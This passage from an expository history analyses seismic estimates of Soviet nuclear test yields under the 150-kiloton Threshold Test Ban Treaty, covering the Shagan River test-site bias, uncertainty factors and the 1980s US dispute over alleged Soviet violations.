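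Part of the difference between 0.35 and 0.45 may come from how the bias is defined. Sykes gives it as 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock. But most American tests were in softer rock than the Soviet tests at Shagan River, and softer rock turns less of an explosion's energy into seismic waves. He puts the overall difference between the sites at about 0.4 to 0.5. An analyst who compares granite with granite should therefore get a different answer from one who compares all Nevada tests with all Shagan River tests.

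### Clues from weapon programmes

Evernden and Marsh also looked for evidence of the bias in Soviet weapons. They cite a 1985 letter from Sykes noting that the Soviet Union had deployed several new missiles between 1973 and 1976. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated from non-seismic information that their warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Five large explosions at Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect had nearly equal magnitudes, between 6.4 and 6.5. If the bias is 0.2, their yields were 600 to 800 kilotons, but no known Soviet warhead was in that range. A bias of 0.35 gives yields of 400 to 500 kilotons, which fits the CIA's estimates.

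They made a similar comparison for smaller explosions. In its first three years of purely underground testing, the United States carried out many tests of only a few kilotons. Without a bias correction, Soviet tests from the first three years of underground testing seem to include none between 10 and 14 kilotons, and the most common yields seem to be 80 to 112 kilotons. As the assumed bias increases, the Soviet pattern becomes more like the American one, and above 0.35 the two are very similar.

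Both arguments depend on assumptions about Soviet weapons. The warhead comparison works only if the Soviets tested those warheads at full yield and the CIA had the yields right. The comparison of test programmes assumes that both countries used small nuclear triggers of about the same yield and tested them in a similar order. Evernden and Marsh thought physics and military needs made this likely, but a country that designed its weapons differently would have a different pattern of tests. These clues are useful mainly because they agree with seismic results that do not rely on the same assumptions.

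### How the official correction grew

According to van der Vink and Paine, the United States had recognised the need for a correction by the mid-1960s. Evernden and Marsh write that the government nevertheless refused to accept the studies of the early 1970s, although they came from within the Defense Department, which had cleared them for publication. The issue became urgent once the limit began to apply in April 1976. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American seismic monitoring network, began to report Soviet yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the claims.

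In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel was deliberately cautious because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet explosion. Evernden and Marsh give the adopted value as 0.2 and say the evidence presented at the time pointed to at least 0.40. In their view, the government imposed the figure by "bureaucratic fiat" and never gave its reasons.

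Critics on the other side thought the government should not have made the change. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, claims in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration introduced the correction rather than confront the Soviet Union, making tests of about 300 kilotons lawful. A newspaper column from about 1982, *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, dates the change to 1978 and describes it as a secret decision that in effect doubled the size of permitted tests. These accounts are consistent on the size of the change. With a slope of 0.75, subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude divides the estimated yield by about 1.85, which would reduce 300 kilotons to roughly 160.

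The Heritage Foundation's account of the motive is less convincing. LONGSHOT had revealed the problem eleven years before the limit took effect, and the main studies came out while Nixon was president. The correction was convenient for an administration that had just accused Moscow and wanted a complete test ban, but an administration that only wanted to clear the Soviets would have had little reason to set the correction at half the value its experts could defend.

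Several more panels of seismologists then advised the government to subtract a larger amount. The Office of Technology Assessment says the government raised the correction several times over the following decade but does not give the values, so the public record of these steps has little detail.

The best-documented revision came in January 1986, when the CIA adopted new procedures that lowered estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent, according to *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (Gordon, 1986) in the New York Times. Panels of outside experts working for the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had recommended the change. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed it, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. He was objecting to seismology in general rather than to a particular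 value of the bias. If he was right, the older, higher estimates, including those behind the Reagan administration's finding of likely Soviet violations, were weakened as much as the new ones.

Gordon does not give the revision in magnitude units, but with a slope of 0.75, a 20 per cent reduction in yield corresponds to about 0.07 units. If the earlier correction was still 0.2 and the new procedures changed nothing else, the total correction would have been about 0.27. If the true bias was 0.35, a 150-kiloton test would still have appeared to be about 190 kilotons. In August 1987 Evernden and Marsh wrote that the government was only then moving towards the proper value.

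The government subtracted the same amount for explosions of every size. By 1988, it had chosen a value suited to explosions near 150 kilotons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Much larger or smaller explosions might need a different correction. Analysts had arrived at the figure by averaging results from several methods, some of which were only partly independent. Averaging reduces the effect of one poor estimate, but not the effect of an assumption that several methods share.

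### Why the evidence stayed indirect

Rock absorbs a wave whichever way it travels, so researchers could compare the two sites without explosions by measuring the heights of P waves from the same distant earthquakes in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk. American seismologists had the Nevada measurements. The Soviet bulletins gave arrival times for Semipalatinsk but not wave heights, so Evernden had to work from delays.

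The data exchange planned in 1974 was a more complete solution because it covered two past weapon tests for every geologically distinct part of each test site. But it was tied to ratification, and van der Vink and Paine note that it did not take place until June 1988. Meanwhile, senators cited doubts about measuring Soviet yields as a reason not to ratify, which held back the data that could have reduced those doubts.

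By 1987, before the official data arrived, a team from the University of California at San Diego was working near Semipalatinsk with support from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. The team's instruments could measure wave heights there and so improve estimates of how much wave energy the mantle absorbed. But analysts also needed the yield of a Soviet explosion to fix the position of the magnitude-yield line for the site, and the instruments could not provide that. American experts first measured a Soviet yield on site in September 1988, during a joint experiment at Shagan River. Three years later, Sykes wrote that this was still the only Soviet explosion whose yield outsiders had determined on site, and that both governments were keeping the official result secret.

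## How uncertain a yield estimate is, and what that means for cheating

American analysts had no Soviet explosion of known yield to check their estimates against, so they attached a wide margin to each one. In August 1986 the State Department put that margin at a factor of two. The next winter, officials explaining the figure to the Senate gave the impression that the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons, twice the limit, and still appear to comply. Whether it could depends on what the factor measures and what kinds of error it includes.

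### What a factor of two means

An uncertainty factor defines a range around a yield estimate that analysts expect to contain the true yield in 95 cases out of 100. They multiply the estimate by the factor to get the top of the range and divide by it to get the bottom. With a factor of two, a test of exactly 150 kilotons should produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100.

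This range extends 150 kilotons upwards but only 75 downwards, because the errors arise in the magnitude, which is a logarithm. In the relation for Semipalatinsk, 150 kilotons corresponds to a magnitude of 6.08. A reading that is 0.23 too high converts to 300 kilotons, and one that is 0.23 too low converts to 75. Equal steps in magnitude are equal ratios in yield, so a symmetrical bell curve of magnitudes becomes a curve of yields with a long upper tail. In general,

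F = 10^(1.96 s/B)

where F is the uncertainty factor, s is the standard deviation of the error in magnitude and B is the slope of the magnitude-yield relation. The 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the middle that enclose 95 per cent of a bell curve. With a slope of 0.75, a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.115 magnitude units.

The long upper tail can mislead anyone who averages yields. Half the estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall below 150 kilotons, but the high ones are further off on average. With an uncertainty factor of two, the plain average of many such estimates would be about 160 kilotons even if nothing was wrong with the method. Averaging the magnitudes first and then converting the result to a yield avoids this.

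Seismologists use 95 per cent by convention, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the choice can make differences between methods look large or small. It calculated the ranges for an explosion measured at 150 kilotons:

| Confidence level | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 118–191 kt | 130–173 kt | 138–164 kt |
| 80% | 96–236 kt | 116–195 kt | 126–179 kt |
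| 95% | 75–300 kt | 100–225 kt | 115–195 kt |
| 99% | 61–372 kt | 88–255 kt | 106–211 kt |

A method with a factor of 1.3 has nearly the same range at 95 per cent confidence as a method with a factor of two has at 50 per cent. The last row is less reliable than the others because real errors follow a bell curve fairly well near the middle, but almost certainly not at the extremes.

### Combining several kinds of wave

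Analysts can reduce random error by measuring the same explosion in several ways. For explosions in Nevada, where analysts can check seismic estimates against known yields, the Office of Technology Assessment gives random uncertainty factors of 1.45 for P waves, 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for seismic moment. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency combined the three into a "unified" magnitude, which reduced the factor to 1.33.

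The calculation weights each measure in proportion to the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so the most precise measure gets the most weight. Log F can stand in for the standard deviation because all three factors use the same 95 per cent convention.

| Measure | F | log F | 1/(log F)² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P waves | 1.45 | 0.161 | 38.4 | 59% |
| Lg waves | 1.74 | 0.241 | 17.3 | 27% |
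| Seismic moment | 2.13 | 0.328 | 9.3 | 14% |
| Combined | 1.33 | 0.124 | 65.0 | 100% |

The inverse variances add up to 65.0. One divided by the square root of 65.0 is 0.124, and 10^0.124 is 1.33. If the three measures gave 170, 140 and 160 kilotons for one test, the weighted average of their logarithms would correspond to 160 kilotons. Dividing and multiplying that by 1.33 gives a 95 per cent range of about 120 to 213 kilotons.

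Combining methods reduces uncertainty because errors that raise one estimate often offset errors that lower another. The full benefit requires the errors to be independent. They appeared to be in the Nevada data, although the same study elsewhere describes the errors of different methods as partially correlated. Three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, have a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the combined factor would be about 1.7.

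Combining methods also cannot remove an error common to the whole site. For the Soviet site, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists expected the combined method to achieve an uncertainty factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for explosions near 150 kilotons, using only stations outside the country. The gap between this and Nevada's 1.33 came mainly from doubt about the test-site bias. Treated as an independent error, that doubt amounts to a factor of about 1.3 to 1.45 in yield, or roughly 0.1 magnitude units. Separate studies had found bias values of 0.35 and 0.45, which also differ by 0.1.

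Calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield was expected to reduce the factor to 1.3. Soviet seismologists, who knew the yields of their own tests, told American colleagues that they could achieve 1.2 there. Radiochemical analysis of the debris has a factor of about 1.1. Lamb gives the same estimates of 1.5–1.6 and 1.3, but he was a contractor on the congressional study, so his agreement is not an independent check. In 1988 both estimates were still forecasts that nobody had demonstrated on Soviet explosions. They applied only to explosions above about 50 kilotons, which distant stations can measure with all three kinds of wave. Below 10 kilotons, small differences in the rock have more effect.

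The official factor of two was therefore the uncertainty of the method in use, which relied mainly on P waves recorded at distant stations, rather than the best seismology could achieve.

### Could a country test at 300 kilotons?

In January and February 1987 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 ...". The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. The 95 per cent probability applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons, and the remaining 5 per cent is split evenly between yields above and below it. A single 300-kiloton test would therefore have a 2.5 per cent chance, or 1 in 40, of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests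 would both be estimated that low is 1 in 1,600, and for three tests it is 1 in 64,000.

A smaller excess is easier to hide. The next table applies the same calculation to other yields, on the assumption that all the error is random.

| True yield | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 kt | 30% | 19% | 9% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| 225 kt | 13% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
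| 300 kt | 2.5% | under 0.1% | almost nil |

*Chance that one test reads as 150 kilotons or less*

These are the chances that a test of known size gives a reading that appears to comply with the limit. To calculate the chance that a test with such a reading was actually above the limit, an analyst must also assume how often the other country tests above it. Given the same reading of 150 kilotons, an analyst who expects frequent cheating will therefore think a violation more likely than one who expects none, even if both calculate correctly.

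Random error helps a violator only by luck, because the country firing a test cannot know in advance which way the error will go. A 300-kiloton test is as likely to be estimated at 600 kilotons as at 150. At one of the 1987 hearings, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked whether a 300-kiloton test might show up as 450. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapon laboratory, agreed that a test of 300 or 350 kilotons could well look like 450 or 500, and that an evader would have to take this into account. Each further test adds another chance of an estimate too high to explain away.

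Systematic error is more useful to a cheat because it does not change from test to test. A bias correction that was 0.1 magnitude units too large would make tests of about 200 kilotons consistently look like about 150. To exploit the error, the violator would have to know its direction and rough size. It would know its own yields, but the United States kept the constants in its equation secret. An American protest about a particular test might have given Moscow a clue. Even then, the violator could exceed the limit only by about the size of the error, and an error in P waves would not necessarily appear in Lg or surface waves.

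The American correction was probably too small for much of the period, which made cheating harder to hide. If the true bias was 0.35 and the correction only 0.2, a 300-kiloton test would have been estimated at about 475 kilotons.

Errors that look random often turn out to be systematic once someone finds the cause, as when Ringdal and Marshall traced part of the scatter at Shagan River to a difference between its two ends. When analysts cannot determine a systematic error, they commonly widen the random margin to allow for it. The official factor of two included such an allowance for the uncalibrated Soviet site. The errors of different tests were therefore correlated, which weakens the figure of 1 in 1,600. *Testing the hypothesis of TTBT (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) compliance* had raised this problem.

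The size of the effect depends on how the factor of two divides between random and shared error. Suppose the random part was 1.45, as for P waves in Nevada. The shared part would then have to be about 1.8. The chance that a single 300-kiloton test is estimated at 150 kilotons or less is still 1 in 40, but the chance that two such tests both are rises from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 120. If the first estimate is that low, the shared error is probably lowering the estimates, so the second is much more likely to be that low too. The odds are still poor for anyone planning a series of such tests, but repetition helps the monitor far less than multiplying the single-test odds would suggest.

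### The case for a stricter standard

The figure of 1 in 40 assumes that the monitor objects to every reading above 150 kilotons. No government could do that, because half the readings from a country testing exactly at the limit would be above it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union fired 20 tests of 150 kilotons, a method with a factor-of-two uncertainty would have a 92 per cent chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or higher. It compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police do not stop a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, but they do stop one whose reading is above 65. By that standard, a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would point to a likely violation.

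Raising the threshold at which the monitor objects reduces false accusations but lets more violations pass. If the monitor objects only to readings above 190 kilotons, a 300-kiloton test passes about once in 10 attempts, and a lawful 150-kiloton test draws an accusation one time in four. If the threshold is 300 kilotons, the lawful test is accused only once in 40, but the 300-kiloton test passes half the time. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a threshold of 195 kilotons would also accuse the lawful test once in 40, but the 300-kiloton test would pass fewer than once in 1,000 attempts. Better accuracy is therefore worth having even if random error gives a violator no dependable advantage, because it lets a government make an accusation it can defend.

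A government planning one or two illegal tests might accept these risks. If it only wanted to confirm the full yield of a single new warhead, it would not matter that it was unlikely to pass ten times. The agreed allowance for slight, unintended breaches also gave it an excuse for a reading somewhat above the limit.

Sceptics also doubted that anyone could reliably bound the systematic error. The Heritage Foundation called any assumption about the bias "at best an educated guess", and pointed out that the first official correction had cut estimates of Soviet yields roughly in half. Since one change of method had moved the estimates that far, it was reasonable to ask how well analysts knew the remaining error. The data exchange promised in the 1974 treaty would not necessarily help, because the Soviet Union could declare false yields for its calibration explosions. A 300-kiloton explosion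 declared as 150 would halve every later estimate that relied on it. The treaty also did not prohibit concealment, such as firing a device in a large cavity to muffle its signal.

There was also the political objection that the odds of a suspicious reading deter a violator only if such a reading has consequences. According to the foundation, Washington had responded to earlier suspicions with diplomatic protests, and Moscow denied the accusations. A government that expected the same response again could reasonably discount the risk of a high reading.

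According to Lamb, the Reagan administration concluded that distant seismic measurements were not accurate enough for what it called "effective verification". *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, repeated that judgment when it compared seismology with on-site measurement. In *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Owens (1987) went further and demanded "foolproof verification" of any testing agreement with Moscow.

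Some of this case is sound. The treaty provided no independent check on the declared yields, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that many experts questioned their value for that reason. Violations were also hard to prove. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), senators wrote that the government's inability to determine whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit was reason enough to negotiate stricter rules.

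Other parts of the criticism are wrong. The Heritage Foundation argued that the uncertainty must approach a factor of four, because estimates already halved by the bias correction still ran to twice the limit. But the correction makes the estimate more accurate by removing the effect of a known difference between two sites, so it should not be counted again as uncertainty. No method could meet a demand for foolproof verification, since even radiochemistry has some error and a country could always exceed a limit by less than the error.

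### What counts as adequate

Whether a treaty is verifiable depends on more than the accuracy of yield estimates. A seismologist can say how often a 200-kiloton test would pass as compliant, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the violator would gain from the test, what it would lose if caught, and how much the monitoring country values the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to a treaty that keeps two countries on opposite banks of a frozen river. The ice must be thin enough to deter people from crossing, so it needs to be thinner when the water is shallow or the far bank holds something valuable. Each country must also guess how much the other values what is on the far bank, and one that distrusts its neighbour will tend to ask for thinner ice than necessary.

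The same uncertainty factor can be adequate for one limit and inadequate for another. With a factor of two, most tests at a limit of 100 kilotons would produce estimates between 50 and 200 kilotons, a spread of 150 kilotons. At a limit of one kiloton, the spread would be only 1.5 kilotons, so a violator would have much less to gain. It also matters where the limit falls relative to the yields that weapons designers need to test. If an important kind of warhead needed a test of 170 kilotons, the crucial violations of a 150-kiloton limit would be just above it, where violations are hardest to prove.

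American officials tightened the accuracy they required of yield estimates between 1974 and 1988. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's study, in 1974 they thought seismology could estimate yields to within a factor of two, at 90 per cent confidence, and that this was adequate for the treaty. The study says the factor would be about 2.5 at the 95 per cent level that officials used later, although the bell-curve calculation gives about 2.3. In the 1980s the administration proposed CORRTEX, a method of measuring the shock wave on site with a buried cable, and claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which became the new acceptable level. The study reports that many people thought officials had chosen 1.3 only because the proposed system could achieve it.

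The study objected to this order of reasoning. It argued that how well a country can monitor a treaty should affect whether the treaty is worth having, but not how much protection the country needs. Van der Vink and Paine later made the harsher charge that opponents of a complete test ban had misrepresented the uncertainties to delay it. They attributed the long wait for ratification more to disagreement about the value of test limits than to disagreement about verification. Both were participants in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported a test ban.

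The change may have other explanations. Kissinger's 1974 remark that estimates might be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two supports the study's account of what officials believed then, but relations with Moscow had since deteriorated and several Soviet tests had aroused suspicion. A country that trusts its treaty partner less may reasonably ask for more evidence, and it may also raise its standard when a better instrument becomes available on acceptable terms. These reasons do not explain why the required figure exactly matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. However, the figure did not make CORRTEX necessary at every large test, because seismologists expected to reach a factor of 1.3 themselves once they had calibrated the Soviet site.

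In 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began by asking the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what level of Soviet evasion he would consider militarily significant, and the Secretary of Energy what the Soviets would need to carry it out. Its published findings do not give the level. The committee concluded that under the new rules for on-site measurement, the Soviet Union could still test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it, but that exceeding the limit significantly would take a long, expensive and risky covert effort. The risk would grow with each additional test. American experts told the committee they could think of no reason why the Soviets would want the slight violations that the remaining uncertainty allowed.

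## The dispute over whether the Soviet Union broke the limit

President Reagan made the first formal public charge on 23 January 1984, in a report to Congress on seven suspected Soviet breaches of arms control agreements. In the accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984), the administration called the evidence about the 150-kiloton limit "ambiguous" and said it had not reached a definitive conclusion. It still judged that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

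Most of the other charges were firmer. The administration said without qualification that Moscow was violating the rules on chemical and biological weapons, and it called a radar in Siberia an almost certain breach of the treaty on missile defences. It used "likely" only for the yield limit and did not explain how that differed from "probable", its word for two charges about missiles. The fact sheet gave no test, yield or bias correction, so outside scientists could not check the finding. Neither country had ratified the treaty that set the yield limit, so the administration relied on the rule in international law that a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before ratification.

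The administration's wording hardly changed for three years. In a second report, which the Reagan Library (1985) dates to 1 February 1985, it reaffirmed that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the limit. On 23 December 1985 Reagan wrote that it "has likely violated provisions" of the treaty, and he repeated this in a message of 10 March 1987, also published by the Reagan Library (1987). The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made the same charge in March 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev*. Two months earlier, the CIA had adopted procedures that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent. Even after that revision, the report of March 1987, as quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, used almost exactly the words of 1984.

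The next report did not include the charge. On 2 December 1987, Reagan told Congress that he would report on the treaty "at a later date" (Reagan Library, 1987).

### The argument for a violation

The public case that the Soviet Union broke the limit rested on two observations about its tests at Shagan River. Several explosions there had body-wave magnitudes well above those of American tests at 150 kilotons. The largest explosions also grew markedly around 1978, about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had already been testing up to the limit before then, the larger explosions must have exceeded it.

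In March 1984 the Heritage Foundation developed the second observation into an argument meant to hold whatever the size of the test-site bias. Explosions in the same area share the same bias, so analysts can compare their yields without knowing how large it is. The foundation said the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976–78. If the earlier tests were near the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. For the later tests to be lawful, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kilotons, and the foundation found it incredible that Moscow would have used less than half its allowance for almost three years. It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit.

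The foundation also thought the Soviet Union had a motive to exceed the limit. By its figures, the Soviet missiles introduced in the late 1970s had warheads in the megaton range, and it thought Moscow was unlikely to have deployed them without testing well above 150 kilotons. It is fair to consider motive when the measurements are ambiguous. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point in its frozen river analogy, in which someone who finds marks on the ice should ask how dangerous the crossing was and what anyone stood to gain from it before deciding that a person made them.

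### What the magnitudes showed

Because of the test-site bias, higher Soviet magnitudes were not in themselves evidence of cheating. With a bias of 0.35 and a slope of 0.75, a Soviet explosion with the same magnitude as a 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have released only about 51 kilotons. The question was whether the bias could account for the whole difference in magnitude.

Sykes and colleagues calculated yields for the six largest explosions at the site from 1976 to 1986, using unclassified data and a bias of 0.35. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces their results:

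| Date | Yield from P waves | Yield averaged with surface waves |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 kt | 149 kt |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 kt | no surface-wave value |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 kt | 161 kt |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 kt | no surface-wave value |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 kt | no surface-wave value |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 kt | no surface-wave value |

The P-wave yields average 152.7 kilotons, with a standard deviation of 13.4. Substituting the two combined values lowers the average to 149.7. Even the estimate of 176 is not unusual for a lawful test. If P waves at Shagan River had the same random uncertainty factor as in Nevada, 1.45, a test of exactly 150 kilotons could produce an estimate anywhere from about 103 to 218. These were also the six largest estimates from a long series, and the largest estimates tend to be those with errors on the high side.

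The surface waves add less support than the second column suggests. They were available for only two of the six tests. Sykes and colleagues had also chosen the bias of 0.35 to make the P-wave yields consistent with the surface-wave yields, so the two averages agree partly because of that choice.

With a smaller correction, the same magnitudes become evidence of cheating. Assuming a slope of 0.75, the six tests would average about 240 kilotons with the correction of 0.2 that the government adopted in 1977, and about 195 kilotons with 0.27, which may be roughly the value after the 1986 revision. Officials and their critics could therefore disagree about compliance even if they agreed on every seismogram.

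The Office of Technology Assessment also looked at the whole programme and found that, with a bias below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The study counts tests from the signing in 1974, but the figure presumably covers only those after the limit took effect, since the Soviet Union lawfully fired several much larger ones in between. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to be over the limit.

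Such readings are bound to occur when a country tests close to the limit. A test of 138 kilotons has about a one-in-three chance of reading above 150 if the uncertainty factor is 1.45, so 30 such tests would produce about 10 apparent violations. But the match between the two countries' counts is weaker evidence than it looks. Analysts had calibrated their equation in Nevada, so the American count reflects mainly random error, while the Soviet count also depends on how they corrected for the bias.

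### Why the tests grew

The Heritage Foundation was right that comparisons within one site avoid most of the bias, but it overstated their accuracy. P-wave magnitudes for equal explosions differ by about 0.15 between the two ends of Shagan River, so moving tests from the northeast to the southwest would raise their apparent yields by almost 60 per cent.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the tests of 1976–78 were, or should have been, at the limit. Sykes found that after July 1973 the Soviet Union tested nothing above 120 kilotons at Shagan River until June 1979. The restraint that the foundation found incredible therefore began there a year before the treaty was signed and almost three years before the limit applied, while the Soviet Union was still free to test at any yield underground.

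During the lull, the Soviet Union held its largest tests at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, including several of 500 kilotons or more in the 20 months between the signing and the start of the limit. Sykes found only three Soviet tests of between 120 and 400 kilotons from 1970 to June 1979, all at Shagan River in 1972 and 1973. The country had used one site for very large explosions and another mostly for smaller ones.

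The limit ended the very large explosions. In a 1984 letter to *Science*, Evernden and Sykes suggested that Moscow had moved its high-yield testing from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan, which would make the largest tests at Shagan River bigger even if they all stayed within the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment treats this as speculation. Their suggestion fits the record of test locations but does not explain why the increase came two or three years after the limit began. Perhaps Soviet designers had finished their urgent work before the deadline, as the Americans had tried to do, and needed tests near 150 kilotons only when the next generation of warheads was ready.

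The tests at Novaya Zemlya also weaken the argument from motive. Soviet designers could have tested large warheads there at full yield before March 1976. After that they could test at reduced yield, as American designers did. Sykes cites a 1985 study by R. E. Kidder, who found that American tests clustered somewhat below 150 kilotons and attributed this partly to reduced-yield tests of more powerful strategic weapons.

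Later Soviet behaviour is a further argument against the charge of violation. In December 1987 Moscow agreed that American experts could use CORRTEX, the buried-cable method, on one or two explosions at its test site. The measurements would fix the magnitude-yield relation for the site and so sharpen the estimates of every earlier test there. If the Soviet Union had been testing at 300 kilotons for years, they would have helped the United States prove it. The Office of Technology Assessment presents this as a non-technical argument. It works better against claims of large violations than small ones, because tests of 165 kilotons would have stayed within the remaining error. It is also weaker because Moscow had earlier rejected American proposals for on-site measurements, and the leaders who agreed in 1987 may not have felt bound to protect their predecessors' record.

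### Judging a whole series of tests

Several readings above the limit are weaker evidence of a violation than they seem, because all the estimates for a site share some errors. Suppose six tests read, on average, 20 per cent above the limit, and each has a random uncertainty factor of 1.45. With no other source of error, six tests of exactly 150 kilotons would give an average that high only about once in 110 tries. If a shared error brings the total uncertainty of each test up to the official factor of two, the chance rises to more than one in four, and averaging a hundred tests instead of six would barely lower it.

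*Testing the hypothesis of TTBT (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) compliance* proposes a joint statistical test that allows for such shared errors, but the result depends partly on the distribution of yields that analysts assume. The assumption most favorable to the accused country is that every large nuclear test was just under the limit. Magnitudes too high even for that assumption would be strong evidence of a violation.

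A series of tests can also show whether a country is observing some limit. If designers keep below a fixed ceiling, the yields bunch just beneath it, and an error in the bias moves the bunch up or down without dispersing it. Sykes later found such a cluster at Shagan River, centred on 138 kilotons, and attributed it mainly to the treaty. The cluster does not show that the ceiling was 150 kilotons, because with a bias 0.1 magnitude units smaller it would be at about 190. A country that knew the Americans were underestimating its tests might also have chosen a ceiling somewhat above the legal one. But if the country had kept testing each weapon at whatever yield it required, the yields would be unlikely to show a ceiling in that range.

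The Livermore laboratory was among the first to study the Soviet tests in this way. Its verification director, Milo Nordyke, reported the result in open testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February 1987. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the statistical studies found that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit and that the best estimate of this limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union of a violation. Twelve days after Nordyke's testimony, Reagan sent Congress another finding of a likely violation.

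The administration might have had secret non-seismic evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment presumed that the finding drew on all available sources. But a review panel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, told Senator Claiborne Pell of this conclusion in February 1987. The panel was judging methods rather than Soviet compliance, but its conclusion makes it less likely that undisclosed evidence outweighed the seismic evidence.

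### How Washington dropped the charge

The US government was divided on the question. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*, which asked Reagan to approve the directive on the 1987 findings, explains that the compliance reports came from an interagency committee. According to Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the committee split three to three that year, with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense judging a violation probable, and the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreeing. They differed mainly over the value of the bias, and Reagan sided with those who thought a violation was probable.

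David Hafemeister, a physicist who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, believes that politics shaped the decision, because a charge of cheating eased the pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. That may help explain why the administration kept the finding in 1987, but it cannot explain the original charge, which Reagan made more than a year before Gorbachev took power.

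Hafemeister writes that President George H. W. Bush reversed the finding in 1990 because of the CORRTEX measurements made at Semipalatinsk in 1988 and a proper allowance for the geological difference between the test sites. Bush sent Congress the fifth report in the series on 23 February that year (Bush 1990, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). Hafemeister thought the matter should have been settled without on-site measurements, because the geophysicists Evernden and Sykes had already argued for the higher bias that the government eventually accepted.

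The US government dropped the charge without certifying that every test had complied. In September 1990, senators still complained that the government could not determine whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined Soviet compliance in a classified report of more than 100 pages, but its published findings do not include its assessment of individual tests.

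### What later disclosures add

The first detailed Soviet disclosure came in 1989, when V. S. Bocharov and colleagues published data on 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk. The yields covered only tests up to 1972, so they could not directly reveal a violation. But analysts could now compare later explosions with ones of known yield at the same site, a method the Heritage Foundation had said was accurate.

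The result contradicted the foundation's position. The published yields included tests of 125, 140 and 165 kilotons in three different parts of Shagan River. Sykes compared them with estimates from a version of his equation calibrated without them and found close agreement. He also found that the largest explosion at the site, about 193 kilotons, took place on 23 July 1973, before the treaty. For later tests to have reached 300 kilotons, the published yields would have to be far too low, and Sykes's separate calibration would have to underestimate yields by a similar amount.

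Smaller excesses are harder to rule out. Sykes's best estimates put five tests from 1976 to mid-1988 above the limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. He judged all of them consistent with compliance but added that his method could not reliably detect an excess of 10 per cent or less. For example, he estimated 154 kilotons for the test announced at 165. He could call an explosion a violation with high confidence only if it exceeded about 190 kilotons, and none after 1976 did.

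The two most likely violations were the tests of 18 August 1979, at 169 kilotons, and 27 October 1984, at 170 kilotons. The earlier list of the six largest tests omitted the first and put the second at 140 kilotons. Two careful analyses of the 1984 test thus differed by 20 per cent, which is a reason not to base an accusation on any single test. Even if all five estimates were exact, the agreed allowance for slight, unintended breaches might have covered the tests.

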